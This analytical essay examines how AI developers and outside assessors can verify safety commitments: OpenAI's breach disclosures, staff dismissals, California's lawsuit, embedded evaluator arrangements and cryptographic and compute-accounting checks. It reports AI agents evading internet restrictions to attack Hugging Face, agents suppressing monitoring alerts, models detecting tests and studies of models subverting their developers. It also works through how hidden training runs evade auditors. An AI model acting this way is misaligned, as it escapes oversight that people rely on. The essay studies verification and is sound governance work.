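OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for the first 54 days. This is evidence about its competence rather than its commitment, since a committed developer with poor monitoring would also have missed it. It still matters to anyone relying on the company's promises, because a developer cannot stop or report a breach it hasn't noticed. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the victim, which is evidence about its candour, or at least about how urgent it thought this was. The total delay was 83 days, just under the three months at which cheating became worthwhile in the earlier example with monthly periods.

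Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that it would now notify the affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI gave up little by apologising, since the prime minister had already made the breach public. The promise of immediate notice is more useful because the next affected party can check whether OpenAI kept it.

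A developer that discloses more incidents than its rivals is not necessarily less safe, because it may have searched for them more thoroughly. OpenAI, for example, found the Medicare breach by searching its old records. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places where they should not have been.

Incidents of this kind also differ from most breaches of an agreement between developers because an organisation whose website an agent has attacked may notice and complain. Secretly training a model or skipping a test has no such victim, so a developer that reports attacks promptly might still conceal that it had broken a limit on the pace of development.

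### What employees can tell outsiders

Some employees would know of any serious breach. Suppose 50 would, and each independently has a 5% chance of revealing it. Someone would then speak up in 92% of cases, so a rival that hears nothing can raise its confidence that there was no such breach from 50% to 93%. If fear reduces each employee's chance of speaking up to 1%, someone does so in only about 40% of cases, and silence raises the rival's confidence only to 62%. Rivals therefore have their own reason to want whistleblowers protected.

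In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They also said staff had to waive the payments that Congress intended to encourage such reports, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint over NDAs*. California's Senate Bill 53 now protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a superior. A rival would usually learn of such a report only if a recipient made it public.

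Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* account published in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help it investigate the Hugging Face attack. Company investigators found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an app OpenAI had not approved. The company said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

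The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and they say the company never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni had been arguing for an agreement among developers to keep the written reasoning of AI models readable. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from it first. Wang faced a different accusation, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail. She says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she immediately reported the one sensitive message she had opened by mistake. Greenblatt denies giving confidential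 information to reporters.

A rival cannot tell from outside which account is right, because a committed developer might dismiss people who leaked its designs, and an uncommitted one might call its critics leakers. OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for an alleged leak after he had sent board members a memo criticising its security. According to Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*, he said he had checked the allegedly leaked document for sensitive information before sharing it. The repetition makes OpenAI's account somewhat less likely, but companies with valuable secrets do sometimes have leaks.

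The dismissals are better evidence of what the remaining staff will do. On 11 September, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. That was a point in the company's favour, but within weeks he had lost his job. He told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, expects people to speak less freely whichever account is true. If they do, rivals should be less reassured by the silence of OpenAI's staff.

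### California's allegations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company misled the public about the safety of its work and knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He says the Hugging Face attack resulted from a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, the Los Angeles Times reports. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

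These are allegations that no court has ruled on, and an attorney general who sues a company will present the facts in an unfavourable light. One detail deserves more weight, because companies rarely exaggerate their own failures. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which KPBS reports is more than it had disclosed publicly. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They suggest weak controls, which a developer committed to safety might also have.

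California also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", namely blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Most companies under investigation have legal reasons to say as little as possible, so we can infer less from this silence than from silence towards a customer or a safety researcher.

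The suit may affect how much developers disclose. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The civil penalties he seeks look small by comparison. At $2,500 per violation, 80 violations would cost each defendant $200,000. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), some of his case rests on OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers may conclude that disclosing failures increases their legal risk. If so, fewer will do it, which will make disclosure stronger evidence of a company's commitment but silence less informative.

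### Easy times and hard times

Even a rival that knew everything about a developer's past conduct might learn little about what the developer would do if the rival pulled ahead. Suppose that in an ordinary quarter a committed developer has a 98% chance of keeping its promises and an uncommitted one has a 95% chance. Three years without a breach would then raise the rival's confidence that the developer is committed from 0.5 to only 0.59, slightly less than the chief executive's statement did. In a quarter when the developer is far behind and keeping its promises would delay it by months, the chances might be 80% and 20%. Compliance in that quarter would raise the rival's confidence from 0.5 to 0.80. But the rival would get this evidence only when the agreement was already under strain, and by then it might have lost its own lead by holding back.

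A developer can also rewrite a promise before it becomes hard to keep, as critics say Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Outsiders then never see whether the developer would have kept the original promise when it was hard to do so, which would have revealed the most about the developer.

OpenAI's two training pauses may have been a partial test. Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race, and if OpenAI was behind when it stopped training, the pauses are stronger evidence than they would be from a leader. But they lasted two weeks and 11 days, and OpenAI used both to repair its own systems. A developer that stopped for six months while a rival took its customers would give far better evidence, and none of OpenAI's public acts in 2026 came close.

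## What outside assessors with inside access can establish

A rival that sees only public conduct cannot tell whether a developer's latest training run followed the company's own rules. An outside evaluator working inside the company with a staff laptop might be able to. Anthropic and OpenAI both began hosting such embedded evaluators in 2026. What a rival can conclude from their work depends on how much the evaluators checked themselves and how much they had to take on trust.

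### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which state how much confidence an audit of a developer justifies. The auditor takes less on trust at each level:

- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and considers the risks of the company as a whole.
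- At AAL-3, the auditor examines the full range of relevant systems and processes and takes little for granted, but still cannot rule out that the company has deceived it about something important.
- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out material deception, which is deception serious enough to matter to the conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to begin at AAL-1, and the leading companies to move to AAL-2 soon. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which assess AI models and so have an interest in wider access.

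AAL-1 was the highest level that assessments reached in practice when the paper came out in January 2026. Most outside assessments then used only public products and information. Developers that gave more access usually did so under one-off contracts, and they could influence what the assessors examined, when they worked and what they published. OpenAI, for instance, has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. A tester who can only prompt a model and analyse its answers has to trust that the company will release the same version, and that its staff are not already using a more dangerous one.

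The tester may also need permission to publish. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. A rival reading the post could not know whether OpenAI would have approved a more damaging one.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons testing a finished model is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing,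 supports its first point.

Inside access does not by itself bring an audit to AAL-4. Suppose a developer has done 1,000 training runs and 20 of them broke a rule. An auditor who examines 50 runs picked at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 20. But if the developer supplies the list of runs and leaves those 20 off, the auditor will find none of them, even by examining all 980 runs on the list. The auditor needs some way to know that the list is complete, such as records of the computing power used that the developer could not have altered.

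Customers and insurers mostly want to know whether a company has been careless, which an auditor can often discover at a lower level. A rival also worries that the company is deliberately hiding something. Lower levels can't prove that it isn't, but they make deception harder, because the company has to falsify more records and involve more of its staff to deceive an auditor with wide access.

A correct finding can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. They want each finding to come with stated assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

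### When two rivals tested each other

Anthropic and OpenAI did some of this checking on each other once, in early summer 2025. Each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight, using simulated settings with some outside safeguards switched off. OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude models on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its rules), false statements and scheming.

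According to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but it was concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well and often declined to answer when they might have been wrong.

Each company chose and ran its own tests, so neither had to trust an intermediary. The results, however, were about models that any customer could already use. Neither company could learn from them whether the other had kept its rules during training, or what it was training next. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested.

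The exercise suggests that the two companies could cooperate during a dispute. Earlier that month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible violation of its terms of use. But testing models that are already on the market exposes few secrets, so the companies' willingness to do it is little evidence of what else they would let a competitor see.

### Short visits in 2026

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at the governance institute GovAI, calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR (2026) judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report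 on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic received a 26-page account of the exercise, and some METR staff received a redacted version.

A rival could infer that Anthropic's published claims had broadly held up under three weeks of attack by a capable outsider, but only for one safeguard at one time. That Anthropic invited the attack is mild evidence about its disposition, although a company that wanted to fix its monitoring for purely commercial reasons would have done the same.

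The second inquiry followed the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on their internet access. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate how the agents had behaved. They had only two days on site at first, but OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

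Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluators could not query the model or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. An investigator with old logs can describe what the agents did. To find out why, the investigator would want to recreate the situation, change one detail and see whether the model behaved differently.

They also had far more material than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones is a critical source, and its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the investigators made these admissions themselves.

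The inquiry could therefore establish much about how the models had behaved in one incident, but not that OpenAI's other runs were free of such behaviour or that OpenAI would contain its agents in future. OpenAI's decision to admit investigators after a public attack is not strong evidence about its disposition either, because it would otherwise have faced prosecutors and customers without any outside account of the incident.

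One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They had deep access to internal code and documents and could speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site, and the devices it issued stayed in the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received 61 pages, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the review ended.

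OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A rival reading the summary therefore has outside evidence that the monitoring had flaws in July, but only OpenAI's word that it works better now.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

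Anthropic announced a broader arrangement on 15 October 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact some details. The highest tier, which includes only METR, adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

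OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and will separately test its monitoring. Transluce will review the evaluations OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment. Goodfire, which specialises in the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

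The table compares three of these arrangements. METR's terms come from NDTV, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The terms for the other two come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

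| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Meant to be ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Code, data, training results and intermediate model versions that bear on agreed claims | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, plus selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
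| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Only staff whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | Only researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can dispute a redaction in public | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
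| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on what staff have said | Results on released models only |

The arrangements differ less in payment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though developers provide access and free use of their models. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot, and OpenAI covers computing power, equipment and workspace. Both developers choose their own assessors, a problem that auditors in other industries have long faced.

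METR's position at Anthropic is the best of the three for judging compliance. If Anthropic's policy requires a certain test before staff may use a new model internally, six people with tools like those the company's own risk assessors use can look up whether the test was run and ask the person who ran it. A rival could then infer that Anthropic kept the rule in the period METR observed. Model architecture, which METR may not see, matters less for such a rule than for an agreement on pace, because a better design can speed up progress without a larger training run.

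SecureBio's review will address a narrower question, whether the evidence in one chapter supports Anthropic's claims there. Because SecureBio needs approval to publish, a favourable review from it would also be weaker evidence than the same review from METR.

Apollo's task at OpenAI is to assess four claims about the models, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026): training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' control, demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, the models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. If Apollo confirms all four, a rival will have some reassurance about the selected models and OpenAI's ability to catch such attempts, but will still not know whether OpenAI followed its other rules.

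Transluce will examine one aspect of OpenAI's practice, the quality of its alignment evaluations. But it may publish only its findings on released models, so a rival worried about an unreleased model will learn nothing about it, even if Transluce has tested it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work may make the models safer without giving a rival much information.

METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single run, the largest of its kind so far, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. This may be the most important run to check for misbehaviour, but an assessor who sees only that run can't detect breaches in the others. Suppose a developer has four large runs and an assessor who sees a run notices 90% of the breaches in it. If the assessor sees one run, and the developer does not know which, the chance of detecting a breach in one of the four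 is 22.5%. With the payoffs used earlier for quarterly checks, a discount factor of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, that chance had to reach 53%, so the assessor would have to see three of the four runs. If the developer knows in advance which run the assessor will see, it can break the rule in another without risk of the assessor detecting it.

Disposition is the hardest thing for any of these teams to assess, because they observe a company in whatever conditions happen to prevail. Records of past decisions might help. If they showed that a company had delayed eight of ten releases to which safety staff had objected, even though it lost sales, a rival would learn who tends to win such disputes. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should have access to governance records and staff interviews. None of the four assignments at OpenAI covers how the company makes decisions. METR has broad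 enough access at Anthropic that it might come across records of past disputes.

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

OpenAI's November terms disappointed critics who had expected the employee-like access that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, said that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees at all. None can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, who called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly.

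Some of this is undisputed. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning that commitment.

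OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most relevant to the claims being examined. A narrow pilot is a reasonable way to start, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027. But Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier, so the lack of standards does not explain why OpenAI's first step was so much smaller.

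The limits on staff contact especially weaken the assessment. Suppose 50 employees know of a breach, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it in a private conversation. An assessor who talks to ten of them has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If the company approves only people who don't know about the breach, the assessor will never hear of it, no matter how many it interviews. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the recent dismissals, an employee who knows of a problem might choose not to report it.

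In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not giving the access it had agreed to, and had taken the assessment's whole scope to be part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only the initial stage. Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and to staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side publicly named a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

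Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) describes Apollo's own concern in similar terms. Apollo is supposed to check the claim that training never rewards subversion. One run cannot establish this, although it might disprove it, since a single clear case would be enough. When the dispute began, Apollo's final report had no date and Transluce was only about to begin.

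A rival judging OpenAI's disposition has some reason not to take its next broad promise at face value, because Altman gave the pledge when it was popular and did not define "employee-like", which left the company room to narrow it. A wider assessment in 2027 would count in OpenAI's favour. Anthropic became more open as its own talks with evaluators went on, a person familiar with them told Reuters, and it eventually gave up its veto over publication, which would be riskier for a company that planned to cheat. This is better evidence about Anthropic than its essays are, though it does not show how the company would behave if it fell behind.

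### What a refusal reveals

When an assessor reports finding no breach, a rival needs to know what the assessor asked to see. Suppose the assessor asks for a record that, if a particular breach had occurred, would reveal it 90% of the time. A compliant developer refuses such a request 20% of the time, to protect its secrets, and a developer in breach refuses it 60% of the time. The rival is initially 50% confident that the developer has complied.

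| What happens | If the developer complied | If it is in breach | Rival's confidence in compliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessor sees the record and finds nothing | 80% | 4% | 0.95 |
| The developer refuses the request | 20% | 60% | 0.25 |
| The assessor finds the breach | 0% | 36% | 0 |

If the published report says only that the assessor found no breach, the rival cannot tell whether the developer had a clean record or refused the assessor. A compliant developer always gets such a report, but a developer in breach also gets one 64% of the time, so the rival's confidence that the developer is complying rises only to 0.61. If the report also states whether the developer refused, that confidence could be 0.95 when it did not and 0.25 when it did.

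How much a refusal lowers the rival's confidence also depends on the reason for it. If the record contained a valuable trade secret, a compliant developer might refuse 55% of the time, and a refusal would lower the rival's confidence only to 0.48. This is why Charnock and colleagues want developers to give evaluators specific reasons when they deny a request. Developers also have more reason to grant requests if they know their refusals will become public.

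Transluce has the clearest version of this right. It can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can explain which questions it could not assess. METR has promised to describe the limits of its work in its report from Anthropic.

Similarly, a rival that knows a passage has been redacted, and that the assessor thinks the passage supports the conclusion, can still give the conclusion some weight. METR (2026) could offer such a judgement in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had shown it the unredacted text and it assessed the redactions against four criteria. The evaluators could not disclose redactions in the summary of OpenAI's monitoring system, so a reader cannot know whether anything important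 is missing.

A careful assessor also says what it did not check. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on evidence that the company did not publish, including a survey of how its staff use its models. In its review of the report's section on automated research, METR (2026) said that it had seen some of this evidence in other work but had not considered whether Anthropic was right not to publish it. A rival therefore knows that METR's approval does not cover that decision.

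Apollo's agreement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, bars it from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team skipped a test. Apollo could check the test records and, if the test is missing, publish that finding. If the records are outside its scope, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

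The rule lowers the false-alarm rate by protecting OpenAI from rumours and mistaken employees. It also lets the company keep the substance of an accusation out of a report. A rival who reads that OpenAI declined to attest to something should become more suspicious, but will not know whether the matter was serious. No disclosure rule can reveal the questions that an assessor never thought to ask, or avoided because it hoped to be invited back.

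### Minimum conditions

Rivals could compare such reports more easily if all assessors described their terms the same way. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has endorsed embedded assessments, publishes AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under. METR proposed in October that developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo largely meets the last of these conditions, but its approved lists fit badly with private interviews.

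The recommendations of Charnock and colleagues go further:

- Assessments should cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents and the alignment of the models.
- Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and should receive anything else they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse.
- Assessments should be continuous, with targeted investigations after serious incidents.
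- Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer may redact sensitive information, but the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether a redaction affects its conclusions.
- A senior employee should answer for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns should go to the board or a similar body. The developer should publish which recommendations it will adopt.

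METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to this list. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews of flexible length only as an interim approach, where continuous reviews are not yet feasible. OpenAI's pilots fall short of even that because their lengths were fixed, at six weeks and four months, and a company that knows when the assessors will leave can postpone whatever it does not want them to see.

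In continuous assessment, evaluators who stay for years will come across trade secrets by accident, and both sides have to divert staff from other work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could supervise the evaluators, restrict what they take off site and require them to wait before joining a competitor. But supervision would make employees less likely to speak freely, so a rival might prefer the other two precautions.

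### Reports for boards and the public

The assessed company gets the fullest findings. Transluce will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public, including every rival, gets a redacted version. Transluce can also take disputes over access to the committee if OpenAI's executives do not settle them. Going to the committee is useful if it is willing to overrule management.

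Rivals also get the assessors' findings late. With quarterly reports, a breach that began the day after one report might stay hidden from them for three months, long enough to make cheating worthwhile in the earlier example. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to escalate serious concerns without waiting for the next report, first inside the company and, as the practice matures, to a government body if other safeguards fail, but they do not list other developers as recipients.

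None of the current assessments certifies to a rival that a developer has kept an agreement. To certify this, an assessor would need a precise commitment to check and permission to tell the other parties the result. Charnock and colleagues mention that embedded assessors could later examine compliance with future promises about pace, but this is outside the three areas they recommend starting with.

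METR might be able to do this for several developers at once. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google DeepMind and Meta also collaborated on its May 2026 study of what AI models could get away with inside the companies that developed them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. A single assessor could apply the same standard to every developer. But it would also learn how advanced each company's AI was, so the agreement would have to restrict what it could tell the others.

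## Technical checks that reveal a fact without opening the company

Technical checks could spare rivals from having to trust a shared assessor with their secrets. They establish one agreed fact, such as how much computing power a training run used, while keeping the model's weights, data and design hidden. They could also supply the hard-to-fake evidence that the third step of the argument depends on.

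### Commit first, check later

The basic tool is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a large file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a hash of its records to commit itself to one version of them without showing them to anyone. If it produces the records later, others can recalculate the hash and see whether anything has changed.

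A developer can use a hash to show whether the model it released is the one outsiders tested. It publishes the hash of the weights when testing starts, and someone compares it with the hash of the released weights. Customers of a closed model never see its weights, so someone trustworthy has to make the comparison on the machines that run the model.

Training records are harder to check, because rivals want to know whether they are true as well as unchanged. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for scientists who want to verify one another's training runs, combines commitments with spot checks:

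1. The trainer divides the run into short segments. For each one it records the state of the model at the start, the data used and the weights at the end.
2. It combines the hashes of these records into a single hash and publishes that on a ledger.
3. Only then does a random draw decide which segments to check. The randomness comes from an event after the commitment, so the trainer cannot predict the draw.
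4. A verifier restores the starting state of each chosen segment, repeats the training steps and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

A successful check shows that the recorded steps lead from one state of the model to the next. It assumes that nobody can alter the ledger or predict the draw. *OVIG* (2026), a related scheme, also assumes that the trainer keeps the evidence available and that most members of the checking committee are honest.

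Whoever repeats a segment needs the model and the data, which a developer would never give a rival. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, suggests a small computing centre that both sides secure. The verifier supplies and guards the chips, while the developer controls what information leaves, which might be only a pass or a fail. Cryptographers can also prove that a computation is correct without revealing its contents, but these proofs are far too slow for frontier models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites one that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger.

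Liu and Sharma's own method records a quick fingerprint of the model at every update and replays a random sample of updates. On a model with 2 billion parameters, it added at most 19% to the running time and 11% to the memory used. But the practical version relies on software that runs on the trainer's machines and supposedly can't be forged or modified by the trainer. Relying on it may be reasonable for a university group hoping to top a leaderboard, but a frontier developer with billions of dollars at stake would have far more skill and motive to break the software.

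### What a random sample catches

Suppose a verifier has a 10% chance of checking each segment and recognises every violation it looks at. It then has a 10% chance of catching a single violating segment. If there are 20 violating segments, the chance of missing all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the verifier has an 88% chance of catching the developer. Spot checks are therefore better at enforcing a limit on a long training run than a ban on one brief experiment.

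The verifier also has to tolerate small differences, because the same program can give slightly different results on different chips. If each segment from an honest developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing its check, the developer would still have a 63% chance of failing at least one of 1,000 checks, so a single failure should not count as proof of a breach. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments the random variation was small compared with the signs of a violation, so a sensible tolerance may solve this problem.

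Like the auditor with an incomplete list of training runs, the verifier can't find work that is missing from the records. If 10 of the 20 violating segments ran on computers the developer didn't declare, only the other 10 can be sampled, and the chance of detection falls from 88% to 65%. If 15 did, the chance falls to 41%, which is too low to deter a breach in the earlier example, where deterrence required 53%.

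### Accounting for computing power

A verifier can compare the computing a company has done with the computing it has declared. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for 20.5 million of them, the verifier still has to determine whether a forbidden project could fit into the remaining 5% or so.

This approach is promising because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, and few companies make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for the goods on an international list of nuclear-related exports. Belfield also describes a proposal for checking chips remotely. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not respond in time may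 be busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns whether a chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing.

Power meters could help estimate how much work the chips do, but only roughly. Baker and colleagues note that a chip may use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its capacity, depending on the task and the programmers' skill. If the verifier assumes that a competent developer reaches 50%, an honest developer that reaches only 40% will seem to have left a fifth of its chip-hours unexplained. Assuming a lower percentage would clear that developer, but it would also let an efficient cheat hide more computation.

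Two proposals from November 2026 apply this idea to companies. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants developers to report regularly how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. He argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research depends on these audited reports, including limits that don't mention computing. For example, a promise to delay internal use of a new model means little if the company has chips that nobody monitors.

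*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company would log each computing job and publish only the totals. In their illustration, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's computing without pacing and 20% with it. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak for a company under strong pressure to cheat, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. Even if this estimate is right for a system that does not yet exist, 6% of a million chips is 60,000, and Baker and colleagues count a project as large-scale when it uses thousands of chips for several months. A 6% error is therefore much less reassuring for a very large company than for a small one.

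### Chips that vouch for their own work

In hardware attestation, a chip holds a secret key and runs only approved system software, which records what the chip computes and signs the record with the key. A verifier who trusts the chip can accept the signature as evidence that a particular program ran on particular data.

A related feature, confidential computing, can let a developer and an assessor test a model without revealing their secrets to each other. The developer supplies encrypted weights and the assessor supplies encrypted test questions. The chip decrypts both only for a program that the two sides have inspected, and then signs the result. Both sides also know which model was tested. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined.

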